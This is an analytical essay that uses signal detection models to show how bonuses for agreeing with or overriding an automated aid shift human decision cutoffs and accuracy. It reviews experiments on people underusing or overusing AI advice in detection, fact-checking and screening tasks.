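An agreement bonus of Δ or more makes the person always agree. Correcting the aid's mistake earns her Δ and going along with it earns her b, so once b reaches Δ she gains nothing by overriding the aid, even when she is certain it is wrong. McLaughlin and Spiess get the same result in an extension of their model where every deviation from a recommendation carries a flat cost. They find a flat cost a less realistic description of how people usually feel about recommendations, but think it fits cases where a designer imposes the cost whatever the outcome.

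Δ should be the amount she expects to earn by being right, which can be far less than the advertised rate. If her employer learns the truth about only 2% of bags and she can't tell which ones, 10 cents per verified right answer is worth 0.2 cents per bag to her. An agreement bonus of 0.2 cents would then be enough to make her copy the aid. Employers who find accuracy hard to measure are therefore the most likely to reach this threshold by accident.

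If hits and correct rejections are worth different amounts, the agreement bonus has one threshold for alarms and another for all-clears. Suppose finding a bomb rather than missing it is worth 30 cents, and clearing a harmless bag rather than searching it is worth 10. A bonus of 10 cents is then enough to make her follow every alarm, but it takes 30 cents to make her accept every all-clear. With a bonus between those amounts, she sends every flagged bag to be searched and still catches some of the bombs that the aid missed.

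The threshold for an override bonus depends on the aid. If the aid is correct with probability p on both signals and noise, its answer multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p). An override bonus o cancels this when (Δ + o)/(Δ − o) equals p/(1 − p), which gives

o = (2p − 1)Δ

A person who had seen only the aid's answer would also gain this much, on average, by agreeing rather than disagreeing (pΔ − (1 − p)Δ). When the bonus for overriding equals that gain, the two cutoffs coincide and the ideal decision maker decides as if the aid weren't there. The threshold is 0.1Δ for an aid that is right 55% of the time, 0.6Δ at 80% and 0.86Δ at 93%, so a small bonus is enough to cancel a weak aid's influence.

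With a larger override bonus, the ideal decision maker sets a higher cutoff after an alarm than after silence, so an alarm makes her less inclined to answer "signal". She still knows that alarms are informative, but the bonus for contradicting them outweighs what she learns from them.

When an aid makes one kind of error more often than the other, a bonus that cancels the aid's influence also moves the decision maker away from the best unaided cutoff. For the airport aid, an override bonus of a little over 7 cents on top of 10 cents for accuracy makes the two cutoffs coincide at a β of 4.3, while the best β for an unaided screener is 7.3. The screener therefore ignores the aid and also answers "signal" more readily than she would without an aid.

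### What the bonuses cost in the worked example

In the worked example from the contingent cutoff model, the person alone is right 69.1% of the time, the aid alone is right 80% of the time, and together they can reach 81.4%. The table shows the results over 1,000 cases, in which the aid makes 200 errors. The second column shows how strongly the person's own evidence must favour the opposite answer before she overrides the aid.

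| Bonus | Evidence needed to override | Agreement | Aid's errors corrected (of 200) | Aid's right answers spoiled (of 800) | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Override, 0.8Δ | 0.44 to 1 | 32% | 181 | 498 | 48.3% |
| Override, 0.6Δ | 1 to 1 | 61% | 138 | 247 | 69.1% |
| Override, 0.5Δ | 1.3 to 1 | 71% | 117 | 172 | 74.4% |
| Override, 0.2Δ | 2.7 to 1 | 88% | 63 | 55 | 80.8% |
| None | 4 to 1 | 94% | 38 | 24 | 81.4% |
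| Agreement, 0.2Δ | 6 to 1 | 97% | 20 | 9 | 81.1% |
| Agreement, 0.5Δ | 12 to 1 | 99% | 5 | 1 | 80.4% |
| Agreement, Δ | never overrides | 100% | 0 | 0 | 80.0% |

A small bonus of either kind does little harm to an ideal decision maker's accuracy, because it first changes the decisions where she was almost indifferent, and in those she was nearly as likely to be wrong as right. A larger agreement bonus can at most reduce the pair's accuracy to that of the aid alone, a loss of 1.4 points. An override bonus of 0.5Δ, half the value of being right, lowers accuracy by seven points, and one of 0.8Δ makes her less accurate than a coin flip.

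The agreement bonus is still a poor use of money. With 10 cents for accuracy, 1,000 cases cost the employer about $81 in pay. Adding 5 cents for agreement raises that to about $130 and yields ten fewer right answers. The person is there to correct the aid's errors, and she now corrects 5 of them instead of 38.

### When the person is the better detector

When the person is more accurate than the aid, the bonus for agreeing is the dangerous one. Take a person with a d′ of 2, who is right 84.1% of the time alone, and an aid that is right 65% of the time. With no bonus, ideal use of the aid raises her accuracy to 85.2%. An agreement bonus of 0.2Δ lowers that to 84.8%, which is still better than having no aid. At 0.5Δ her accuracy is 82.4%, which is worse than having no aid, and at Δ she simply copies the aid and is right 65% of the time. The aid stops improving her accuracy once the bonus reaches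 about 0.32Δ.

Under this rule, even an aid with no information makes her decisions worse. If its answers are coin flips and agreement pays 0.5Δ, her accuracy falls to 80.7%. She knows the answers are uninformative, but half the time the payment is for the wrong response, and in doubtful cases she agrees with the aid to collect it.

An override bonus has a natural limit for this pair, which it lacked for the first. At 0.3Δ it cancels the aid's influence and returns her to 84.1%, a loss of only the 1.1 points the aid had added. Above that she starts favoring the answer opposite to the aid's, and at 0.5Δ she is down to 81.7%.

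### Paying only for correct overrides

With a bonus g for correct overrides, a correct rejection after an alarm earns Δ + g, and the other three outcomes pay the same as before. U becomes (Δ + g)/Δ after an alarm and Δ/(Δ + g) after silence. Each cutoff moves towards the other by ln(1 + g/Δ).

To cancel the 80% aid, 1 + g/Δ has to equal 4, so g has to be 3Δ. That is five times the plain override bonus that does the same. For the familiar 4 cents on top of 10, the worked example gives these results:

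| 4-cent bonus for | Correct |
|---|---|
| Nothing (accuracy pay only) | 81.4% |
| Correct overrides | 81.0% |
| Any agreement | 80.6% |
| Any override | 77.7% |

The two override bonuses lead to different decisions in doubtful cases. If she thinks there is a 35% chance that the aid is wrong, the plain bonus makes overriding worth 7.5 cents on average (4 cents for certain plus a 35% chance of 10 cents), while agreeing is worth 6.5. So she overrides an answer that she believes is probably right. Under the correct-override bonus, overriding gives her a 35% chance of 14 cents, which is worth 4.9 cents, so she agrees. The chance that the aid is wrong has to be at least 42% before overriding pays under the correct-override bonus, but only 30% under the plain bonus. A correct-override bonus of any size can't make her override an answer she knows to be right.

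A bonus paid only for correct overrides still distorts the ideal decision maker's choices, because being right earns her 14 cents when the aid is wrong and only 10 when the aid is right. When the chance that the aid is wrong is between 42% and 50%, she overrides it even though it is probably right. If the bonus equals Δ, so that a correct override pays double, she gives the aid half the weight it deserves and scores 79.2%, slightly below the aid alone. An employer might well introduce such a rule to encourage vigilance, and it looks harmless because it never rewards a mistake.

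An independence bonus avoids this problem in the model. Once she has solved the case herself, being right pays the same extra amount whichever answer the aid gave, so U stays at 1 whether or not the aid raises an alarm. The bonus can only have an effect by changing whether she examines the case.

### Fines for wrong overrides, and where they come from

A fine for a wrong override is the mirror image of a correct-override bonus. If the fine is f, it divides β after an alarm by 1 + f/Δ and multiplies β after silence by the same factor. McLaughlin and Spiess build their main model on this kind of payoff. In their example of the judge, let c₁ be the cost of jailing someone who would have behaved, c₂ the cost of releasing someone who reoffends, and f the extra cost of such a release if the algorithm had recommended jail. After that recommendation the judge releases the defendant only if she puts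 his chance of reoffending at or below

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂ + f)

If c₁ and c₂ are both 1, an extra cost of 2 lowers the limit from 50% to 25%. She then jails a defendant whose risk she estimates at 30%, an estimate that already takes the algorithm's opinion into account.

They prove that as the extra costs grow, adherence to the recommendation never falls, and in the limit she departs from it only when she is certain. They also prove that the loss from wrong decisions never falls as these costs grow, and that in some situations she does worse with any recommendation than with none. To show that such situations exist, they use a person with much better information than the machine and very high extra costs, the same combination that badly harms the decisions of the 84.1% person in the bell-curve model.

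In one of the paper's examples, a judge and an algorithm each see a number drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome is bad if the two add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends jail when its number is above one half. If both errors are equally bad, a judge on her own errs in 25% of cases, and one who makes ideal use of the recommendation errs in 12.5%. With an extra penalty of 2 for wrongly defying a recommendation to jail, the paper's thresholds imply an error rate of 14.1%. If the penalty for defying either recommendation is large enough, she always copies the algorithm and errs in 25% of cases again, so the employer gains no accuracy by paying for the algorithm.

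Malpractice law can work like such a fine. McLaughlin and Spiess point out that to avoid a lawsuit, doctors who cause harm have to show that they followed accepted practice, which is easier if an algorithm agreed with them. A hiring manager can explain a bad hire more easily if every indicator was positive. These penalties also tend to follow only one kind of error. A doctor who orders an unnecessary test may annoy an insurer but is unlikely to be sued. Nobody finds out how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released, or how a rejected applicant would have performed.

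A one-sided fine moves only one cutoff. In the worked example, if wrongly dismissing an alarm costs Δ extra and wrongly defying an all-clear costs nothing extra, the hit rate rises from 81.4% to 83.4% and the false-alarm rate from 18.6% to 21.2%. Part of what looks like greater trust in the aid is then a general shift towards answering "signal", and telling the two apart requires looking at both cutoffs.

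The second source they propose is psychological. Prospect theory, an account of how people make risky choices, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses against a reference point, and that losses weigh more than gains. If the recommended action sets the reference point, a wrong override feels like a loss and a right one like a gain. McLaughlin and Spiess show that this leads to the same choices as the extra cost in their model. If losses weigh twice as much as gains, an otherwise ideal person in the worked example would score 80.7% with no bonus or fine. The theory does not establish whether people actually use the algorithm's recommendation as their reference point.

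Their remedies change the aid rather than the pay. If people adhere too much to one of the two recommendations, the algorithm should usually give that one less often. It can also answer "don't know" in the middle range, where its information is weakest. If nobody is punished for mistakes made after "don't know", some way of using this third answer will always do at least as well as the better of the person and the machine, each working alone. When the algorithm displays a risk score instead of a recommendation, hiding middling scores can also help, even though this removes information. An ideal user without the extra penalty would always do better if they could see the score.

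### Rewards and fines in a single number

Real jobs often combine praise for catching the machine's mistakes with blame for wrongly overruling it. Lagziel and Tsodikovich (2024), in *Working with AI*, analyse both together. They assume that, whatever the truth and whatever her own answer, the decision maker prefers the AI to be wrong. The AI's error shows that she is better than the machine if she is right, and lets her share the blame if she is wrong. Their results hold even if she has only one of these motives.

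The ratio γ summarizes the ideal decision maker's motives. It is what she gains by being right instead of wrong when the AI is wrong, divided by the same gain when the AI is right. In the contingent cutoff model, γ multiplies β after an alarm and divides it after silence. A bonus g for correct overrides makes γ equal to 1 + g/Δ, and a fine f for wrong overrides makes it 1/(1 + f/Δ).

If a correct override earns a bonus and a wrong one incurs an equal penalty, the two effects cancel and γ is 1. A screener who earns 4 cents extra for a correct override and loses 4 cents for a wrong one has a 14-cent difference between right and wrong whatever the aid recommends, so she keeps the cutoffs that are best for accuracy. This scheme makes pay for disagreeing more variable, but it doesn't make disagreeing more or less attractive to an ideal decision maker who cares only about average pay. A risk-averse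 person would presumably still disagree less often.

Their assumption excludes the plain bonuses. Under an agreement bonus, a screener who is right would rather have the aid be right too, since that pays 14 cents instead of 10. Under a plain override bonus, a screener who is wrong would rather have the aid be right, since that pays 4 cents instead of nothing. The interpretation in terms of rivalry and blame therefore doesn't carry over to these bonuses, but the algebra of γ still works for both. For the agreement bonus it gives (Δ − b)/(Δ + b), the same multiplier as before.

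One of their main findings is that a better AI can lead to worse decisions. In their model the person's own evidence is a simple yes or no, so she switches abruptly from one strategy to another. In one example, 60% of cases are noise, the person is right 80% of the time and γ is one half, as it would be if a fine equal to Δ doubled the cost of being wrong after an override. While the AI is right just under 75% of the time, her best strategy is to answer "signal" only when she and the AI both favour it, which makes her right about 81% of the time. Once the AI's accuracy passes 75%, she copies it, and her accuracy drops to 75%, below the 80% she would reach alone.

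The reverse happens with a γ of 2, which corresponds to a correct-override bonus equal to Δ. Paired with an AI that is right 80% of the time, a person who is right just under 75% of the time on her own uses both sources and is right 81% of the time. If training raised her own accuracy to just over 75%, she would go by her own judgement every time, and the pair's accuracy would fall to about 75%. At much higher values of γ, she would contradict the AI even when her own evidence supported it.

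These cliffs depend on the yes-or-no evidence. In the bell-curve model, the decision maker's evidence comes in degrees, so as the aid improves she gives up her weakest overrides first and accuracy changes smoothly. Yes-or-no evidence also makes small bonuses look safer than they are. If the person and the AI are both right 80% of the time in the model of Lagziel and Tsodikovich, a correct-override bonus of up to half of Δ changes nothing, whereas in the bell-curve model every bonus moves the cutoffs a little. Lagziel and Tsodikovich suggest that an outside party could choose rewards and liability to maximize correct decisions. For a decision maker as rational as theirs, the simplest choice is a γ of 1. Other values become worth considering when she is less than ideal.

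### When a distorting bonus improves decisions

Every bonus considered so far lowers the accuracy of a person who was using the aid ideally, or at best doesn't change it. But a bonus can help someone who misuses the aid if it pushes against her error. In the worked example, a person who makes half the optimal shift treats an aid that is right four times in five as if it were right two times in three, and her accuracy is 79.2%. An agreement bonus of Δ/3 makes (Δ + b)/(Δ − b) equal to 2, which adds the missing ln 2 to each cutoff's distance from the middle. Her accuracy rises to 81.4%, the best the pair can do.

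More generally, someone who uses a fraction r of the best separation needs a bonus for which

ln[(Δ + b) / (Δ − b)] = (1 − r) × ln[p / (1 − p)]

An override bonus can correct overuse of the aid, and its size is calculated in the same way. If the person who is 84.1% accurate gives the 65% accurate aid twice the weight she should, this lowers her accuracy by about a percentage point, and an override bonus of 0.3Δ restores it. The same bonus would make an ideal user ignore the aid, so the employer has to know whether she is overweighting the aid or already using it ideally.

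That is hard when one pay rule covers a whole team. If everyone in the worked example gets the Δ/3 agreement bonus, each person who was making half the shift gains 2.2 points and each ideal user loses 0.6. The team improves overall if more than about 22% of its members were making half the shift and the rest were ideal. So when the aid is better than the staff, the bonus can be worthwhile even if the employer is unsure who needs it. When the staff are better than the aid, they lose more from agreeing too much and gain less from correcting underuse.

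A bonus also has to address the cause of people's errors. In the worked example, people who flip a coin whenever the aid disagrees with them score 74.6%. An agreement bonus would probably make them side with the aid every time, which would raise their score to 80%. They would still fall short of the 81.4% they could reach by weighing their own evidence against the aid's.

All of this assumes that she responds fully to the bonus. People who give an aid too little weight may well do the same with a bonus, and Meyer and Kuchar review many experiments in which people adjusted their cutoffs too little in response to payoffs. If she makes only half the shift that the Δ/3 bonus calls for, she reaches 80.9%. If she makes a third of it, as the participants in Locke and Robinson's reanalysis did when one answer paid more, she reaches 80.5%. Getting her to 81.4% would take a bonus of 0.6Δ in the first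 case and 0.78Δ in the second. These bonuses cost more and are closer to the size at which a fully responsive colleague would stop overriding altogether.

A more direct comparison of money and information suggests that the problem is real. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, asked 319 online participants which of two squares contained more dots. In some conditions, a cue told them that one side was three times as likely to be correct. In others, a correct answer earned three points on one side and one point on the other. The ideal shift in the cutoff is ln 3 in both cases, the same as for an agreement bonus of 0.5Δ. Participants moved their cutoffs less in response to the points than to the probabilities.

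One possible explanation is that people dislike giving an answer they believe is wrong, even when it would earn them more on average. An agreement bonus rewards such answers in doubtful cases. However, the dots task is indirect evidence about a bonus paid for agreeing whether or not the answer is right, because it had no automated aid and gave the extra points only for right answers.

Pressure in the opposite direction, against following an aid, does change how people use it. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 freelancers to categorize blurred images with help from an AI that was right 85% of the time. They gave their own answer first and could then switch to the AI's. An evaluator scored them, and the scores influenced who got a better-paid second job. For some freelancers the evaluator saw only their accuracy, and for others the evaluator also saw how often they had switched.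 Making the switching visible reduced it from 30.5% of cases to 26.2%, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%.

Almog models a penalty for agreeing with the AI. A worker should switch to the AI's answer when her confidence in her own is below the AI's accuracy, κ. If she expects the evaluator to penalize each switch by the equivalent of λ right answers, she switches only when her confidence is below κ − λ. An agreement bonus would make λ negative. In a later stage, returning workers rated each other's records and penalized three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, which puts λ at a little over a third. With an 85% accurate AI, a worker who expected such a penalty would keep any answer she was more than about 52% sure of.

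In that model, any reward or penalty for switching lowers accuracy because the worker already judges her own confidence and the AI's correctly. The freelancers probably didn't. Even when nobody could see their switching, they scored about six points lower than they would have by always taking the AI's answer. A modest reward for switching might have raised their accuracy, but the experiment didn't include one.

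## How do people use automated advice when they are paid only for being right?

To choose between a bonus for agreeing with an aid and one for disagreeing, an employer needs to know whether people underuse or overuse the aid when both pay the same. In most laboratory detection tasks people underuse it, and they lose more accuracy by doing so when the aid is good.

### Seven ways to use a 93% accurate aid

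The most detailed measurements come from Bartlett and McCarley, whose participants judged whether images of blue and orange pixels were mostly blue or mostly orange. Each pixel had a 52% chance of being the image's main colour, so nobody could sort the images perfectly by eye. Each person judged 100 images alone and 100 with an aid that was right 93% of the time. The researchers told participants how accurate the aid was, let them practise with it, and told them after every image whether they were right. Participants received a flat 10 Australian dollars. In one of the three experiments they also won or lost five points per answer, which made no clear difference to how well they used the aid.

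Participants were right about 84% of the time on their own and about 90% with the aid. If they had ignored the images and copied the aid, they would have scored 93%. Under the contingent cutoff model, someone who is 84% accurate alone could reach at most about 95% with the aid.

In two of the experiments, the aid displayed the strength of its evidence, for example "Orange 2.14". Participants seem to have ignored these numbers, since the aid raised their d′ by 0.48 and 0.58 in the experiments with the numbers and by 0.55 in the one without them. They could have accepted the aid's answer when the number was high and trusted their own eyes when it was low. Bartlett (2018), in *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use*, also tried confidence ratings, likelihood ratios and verbal descriptions, and participants used the aid inefficiently in every format.

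To find out how people were using the advice, Bartlett and McCarley calculated the d′ that each participant would have reached with seven strategies. A positive number in the last column means that participants did worse than they would have with that strategy.

| Strategy | How the person reaches an answer | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages her own evidence and the aid's, giving more weight to the more sensitive of the two | +1.00 |
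| Uniform weighting | Averages the two with equal weights | +0.92 |
| Ideal contingent cutoffs | Moves her cutoff by the right amount after each answer from the aid | +0.69 |
| No/no | Answers "no signal" only if she and the aid both favour it | +0.46 |
| Best decides | Leaves every decision to whichever is better, herself or the aid | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Takes the aid's answer in 93% of disagreements | +0.11 |
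| Coin flip | Takes the aid's answer in half of disagreements | −0.27 |

Probability matching came closest, and Bartlett and McCarley suggest that designers use it for rough forecasts of how well a person and an aid will do together. But it describes participants' behavior poorly. Someone who deferred to the aid in 93% of disagreements would appear to have cutoffs very far apart, and participants' cutoffs were much closer together. None of the seven strategies matched both participants' sensitivity and their cutoffs.

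### Why people lose more with better aids

A 93% accurate aid deserves a lot of trust, so people have plenty of room to underuse it. Bartlett and McCarley (2020), in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, compared aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The two better aids improved people's performance and the 60% aid didn't. But people did nearly as well as possible with the 60% aid and fell far short of what was possible with the better ones.

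This doesn't mean that people understood the weak aid better. The ideal user gives a weak aid very little weight, so people who give every aid little weight happen to be close to ideal when the aid is bad. The contingent cutoff model can illustrate this with a person who is right 84.1% of the time alone and who always overrides the aid when her own evidence favours the opposite answer by more than two to one:

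| Aid's accuracy | Evidence an ideal user needs to override | Ideal user's accuracy | Accuracy if she always needs 2 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 to 1 | 84.6% | 84.4% |
| 85% | 5.7 to 1 | 90.7% | 88.6% |
| 96% | 24 to 1 | 96.7% | 90.4% |

A worker paid only for being right becomes more accurate as the automated aid improves, and she and her employer may notice only that improvement. But even with the best aid, she makes more than twice as many mistakes as the aid would make alone.

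*Leaving money on the table*, a 2025 study by Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett, Wickens and McCarley, extended this to task difficulty. Its 127 participants worked with and without an aid, and the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty varied between participants. Aided performance fell furthest short of the optimum when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, and the researchers call the loss of accuracy substantial. They explain that people don't increase their reliance on an aid enough when it gets better or when they need it more.

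Difficulty matters because a less sensitive person has to move her cutoffs further. Suppose two people use the 93% aid and both move their cutoffs by 0.65 standard deviations. One is 84% accurate alone, so this is half her ideal shift, and she ends up about 2 points below her best possible accuracy. The other is only 69% accurate alone, so it is a quarter of her ideal shift, and she ends up almost 9 points below her best.

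People may do worse in real tasks than in these abstract ones. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) reports that people searching bags with an aid fell far short of optimal performance and did much worse than people in the abstract signal detection experiments.

### Small shifts or random deference?

Researchers have usually explained underuse of automated advice by saying that people shift their decision cutoffs too little in response to it. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022 preprint, later published in a journal as Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) calls this a "sluggish" contingent cutoff strategy and tests it. In the dots experiments, the ideal cutoffs were 1.19 standard deviations to either side of neutral. Participants' estimated cutoffs were −0.54 and 0.60, about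 half as far apart as the ideal ones.

Random deference could produce the same numbers. A person who defers at random accepts the aid's answer in some share of disagreements, no matter how sure she is of her own. The coin-flip strategy is one example.

Bartlett and McCarley fitted both accounts to their data, and the two fitted about equally well. The cutoff account scored 2375 and random deference 2374, on a measure where lower is better and a gap of 3 to 7 counts as considerable evidence. The researchers lean towards the cutoff account because random deference fitted well only if people's rates of deferring were spread evenly from never to always, and they consider it unlikely that people have no common tendency at all.

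People may really differ that much, however, and participants' accuracy raises a problem for the cutoff account. A person who is right 84% of the time alone and makes half the ideal shift should be right about 93% of the time with this aid. If she flipped a coin whenever she and the aid disagreed, she would be right 89% of the time. The participants averaged 90%, which is lower than if they had all made half the ideal shift and looked at the images as carefully as before. Small shifts can still be the main cause if some people made nearly the full shift and others almost none, or if people looked less carefully when they had the aid.

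The two accounts predict different responses to a bonus. Suppose the same aid makes 67 errors in 1,000 cases. If the same person makes half the ideal shift, she overrides it about 88 times and is right about half the time. An agreement bonus of a little under 0.6Δ would move her cutoffs to the ideal position if she responded to it fully. She would drop her weakest overrides first, leaving about 35, of which 72% would be right, and her accuracy would rise to 95%.

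If she instead flips a coin at each disagreement, she overrides the aid about 102 times and is right in only 28% of them. Suppose an agreement bonus then leads her to accept the aid's answer in four out of five disagreements. She now overrides it 41 times, but still only 28% of her overrides are right, because she has dropped right and wrong ones at the same rate. Her accuracy rises from 89% to 91%, and it can never exceed the aid's 93%. An experimenter who adds an agreement bonus can therefore tell the accounts apart by checking whether the remaining overrides are right more often than before, but not by checking the agreement rate, which would rise either way.

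### Fact-checkers who overrated their own evidence

In the dots experiments, participants had little reason to care about their score. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid people for accuracy. In the main experiment, 1,501 online participants each judged whether 30 statements taken from Wikipedia were true or false. They saw a percentage from OpenAI's GPT-4o for how likely each statement was to be true, and they could search the web, which the model couldn't. Each correct classification earned 35 cents, and more accurate probability estimates of their own raised participants' chances of winning another $20 in a lottery.

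The researchers had adjusted the AI's percentages so that, for example, about 80% of the statements it rated at 80% were true, and they told participants that they could take the numbers at face value. People got 73.5% of statements right, and the AI alone would have got 73.3%. People did better than the AI when its estimate was 50%, and so no help to them, getting 62% right. But when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had followed it.

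In a second experiment, showing people the AI's estimate raised their accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. Accuracy was 74.9% when the AI decided the statements on which its estimate was far from 50% and people who could see the estimate decided the rest. It was 74.7% when people decided the rest without seeing the estimate. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from preventing people from wrongly overruling the AI.

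People may underuse automated advice because they distrust the machine or because they are overconfident in their own judgment. The participants' own probability estimates suggest overconfidence, since 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true and 16% of those they rated as certainly true were false. To separate the two causes, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how people combined their own evidence with the AI's. In a simple version of the model, a person expresses the evidence from each source as odds and raises them to some power. A power of 1 gives a source the weight it deserves, and a lower power gives it too little.

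For the fact-checkers, the power was 0.8 for the AI's estimate and 1.6 for their own evidence. They treated odds of 4 to 1 from the AI as if they were about 3 to 1, and odds of 4 to 1 from their own research as if they were about 9 to 1. In a simulation based on a more flexible version of the model, correcting their overconfidence in their own evidence raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their underweighting of the AI's estimate raised it by 0.1. The researchers hadn't pre-registered this analysis, and it assumes that everyone combines evidence in the same way. The finding that people would often have done better to go along with the AI doesn't depend on this analysis.

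An earlier study of professional radiologists, also led by Agarwal, found the opposite cause. The radiologists' powers were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for their own evidence, so they gave their own evidence about the right weight but heavily discounted the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. This is only a guess, because it rests on one study of each group.

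A yes-or-no answer depends on the weight a person gives one source relative to the other. The fact-checkers gave the AI half the weight it deserved relative to their own evidence, much like the participants in the dots experiments, and the radiologists gave it about 30% of the weight it deserved. But the cause of the underuse affects how well a bonus works. An agreement bonus of Δ/3 doubles the odds a person needs before it pays her to override the aid, and she compares those required odds with the odds as she sees them. If she exaggerates her own evidence as much as the fact-checkers did, she reaches the required odds too easily, and the real evidence she needs goes up by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with 2.2 for someone like the radiologists. Overconfident people therefore need a larger bonus, though telling them how often they are wrong might cost less.

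The pattern of larger losses with better aids shows up here too. In the August 2026 version of the paper, the researchers calculated what would happen if people responded to estimates from a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, as they had to GPT-4o's. The newer model was right on 86.4% of a sample of 5,000 statements, but people who saw its estimates and made the final decision would be right on about 83%. Their involvement would therefore lower accuracy by more than three percentage points, whereas with GPT-4o on the same sample it adds almost one. This projection relies on 2024 data, and people may come to trust a model more once they've seen how good it is.

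### Looking less and still overruling the aid

The fact-checkers also worked less when the AI's estimate was close to 0 or 100%. They spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one it rated at 50%. In the second experiment, people used outside sources for 63% of statements and took about 45 seconds per statement with the AI's estimates, compared with 69% and 48 seconds without them.

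A person can trust the AI enough to stop checking its advice and still underuse that advice, because the two decisions happen at different times and for different reasons. She first decides whether a web search is worth the trouble, and if the AI's estimate is 95%, it probably isn't. Even an ideal decision maker with something better to do would search less in that case. Once she has glanced at the statement, she has some impression of whether it is true and must decide how much weight to give that impression. If she is overconfident, she gives a hasty impression nearly as much weight as a careful one.

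Looking less carefully does little harm to someone who knows she has done so. The person who is 84% accurate alone, with a d′ of 2, reaches about 95% with the 93% accurate aid if she weighs its advice ideally. If she looks less carefully and her d′ falls to 1.6, ideal weighting still gives her about 94%. But if she was making only half the ideal shift in her cutoffs and leaves them where they were, her accuracy drops from 93% to 90%. Weaker evidence calls for a larger shift, so her cutoffs have now moved only 40% as far as they should have.

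That 90% happens to match the score of Bartlett and McCarley's participants. The researchers assumed in their models that people looked as carefully with the aid as without it, so reduced effort could explain some of the shortfall they found.

The fact-checkers put in less effort when they saw the AI's prediction, but Agarwal and colleagues estimate that this made their own evidence hardly any worse overall. The clearest drop was for statements the AI rated below 25%, where the share of answers people would have got right from their own evidence alone fell by 2.7 percentage points. People lost much more accuracy through the weight they gave their evidence than through spending less time collecting it.

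An employer may want people to give the aid more weight and also to look at the evidence themselves, but neither bonus achieves both. An agreement bonus encourages people to give the aid more weight, but it also gives them less reason to look, since they'll overrule the aid less often whatever they find. An independence bonus gives people a reason to look, but it doesn't teach overconfident people to discount what they see.

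### Willingness to switch and the ability to tell good advice from bad

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) examines how people choose between an AI's answer and their own once they know that the two differ. It uses 10 existing datasets containing over 41,000 decisions, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrests. The paper applies signal detection theory to the advice. Switching to the AI's answer counts as a hit when that answer is correct and as a false alarm when it is wrong. The d′ calculated from these rates measures how well people tell good advice from bad, and c measures how reluctant they are to switch at all.

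When the AI disagreed with a person's initial answer and was correct, people switched to its answer 34% of the time. When it disagreed and was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time. People mostly kept their own answer whatever the advice, so the 80% figure mainly reflects that habit rather than good judgement. The two rates give a d′, which measures how well people distinguished correct advice from wrong advice, of about 0.4, which is very low. They give a c of about 0.6, which means a strong reluctance to switch.

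Per 100 cases, the AI disagreed with people about 34 times, and it was right in about 21 of those and wrong in about 13. At these rates, people end up right in between 17 and 18 of the 34 disagreements. They would have been right in 21 if they had always switched to the AI's answer. Their ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) was so low that even the best possible willingness to switch would have raised this only to about 21.5. Always switching would therefore have recovered most of what they lost by being reluctant. An agreement bonus affects willingness to switch. To do much better than the AI, people would have to recognize its mistakes, and a bonus can improve that only if it gets them to examine cases more closely.

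Berger and colleagues also tested an arrangement in which nobody sees the AI's answer. If a person and the AI agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the advice. The second person sided with the AI's correct answers 71% of the time, about twice as often as people who had to abandon their own answer to do so. The second person also accepted more of the AI's mistakes, rejecting only 47% of them, but correct advice was more common than incorrect advice. The arrangement was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than showing people the advice, although it needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. The second person had the same evidence but no earlier answer to defend, which suggests that people shown the advice held on to their answers for reasons other than the evidence.

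The averages hide large differences between tasks. In one dataset, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Alone they were right 51% of the time, barely better than guessing, while the AI was right 87% of the time, yet they were still reluctant to take its advice. A bonus for agreeing could have helped a lot there. In another dataset, people judged whether book reviews were positive or negative, and they were slightly more accurate than the AI (88% against 84%). They were about as willing to switch as not, and paying them to switch more would probably not have helped. People who were bad at a task did not consistently take more advice than people who were good at it. Explanations from the AI did not consistently make people more willing to take its advice or better at telling good advice from bad.

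### When people rely on an aid too much

Many researchers have reported the opposite problem, that people accept bad advice. Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Even an ideal user who is 84% accurate alone goes along with about 62% of the 93% aid's errors, so she would seem over-reliant in a study that counts only how often people accept wrong advice. Still, bad advice did mislead people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, even though they took too little advice overall. When the AI was wrong, people with advice were about 5 percentage points less accurate than people without it. When the AI was right, which was 77% of the time, they were about 5 points more accurate.

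There is better evidence of overuse when an aid, or an improvement to it, makes people's decisions worse. Bartlett and McCarley cite a 2004 mammography study by Alberdi and colleagues as an example of people doing worse with an aid than without one. Agarwal and colleagues discuss a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which people given more precise AI predictions cut their effort by nearly 40% and were less accurate overall than people given less precise ones. People's effort mattered more in that setting than in fact-checking, and the better predictions didn't make up for the reduced effort.

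This suggests that people are more likely to overuse advice when checking it takes work and accepting it unchecked is easy. In the dots task, participants could see the evidence on the screen in a moment, so they always had an impression of their own that they could overweight. A person who hasn't examined a case has no impression of her own to weigh against the aid's answer, so she'll agree with it even if she doesn't think much of it. Berger and colleagues add that people may default to an AI's suggestions when they are under time pressure or know that the AI is generally better.

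Participants in the dots experiments underused the aid even though they saw its answer before the image, and so had no earlier answer of their own to defend. Bartlett and McCarley cite earlier evidence that people depend on an aid about equally whether they answer before or after seeing its advice. The participants also underused the aid despite being told how accurate it was and getting feedback on every answer.

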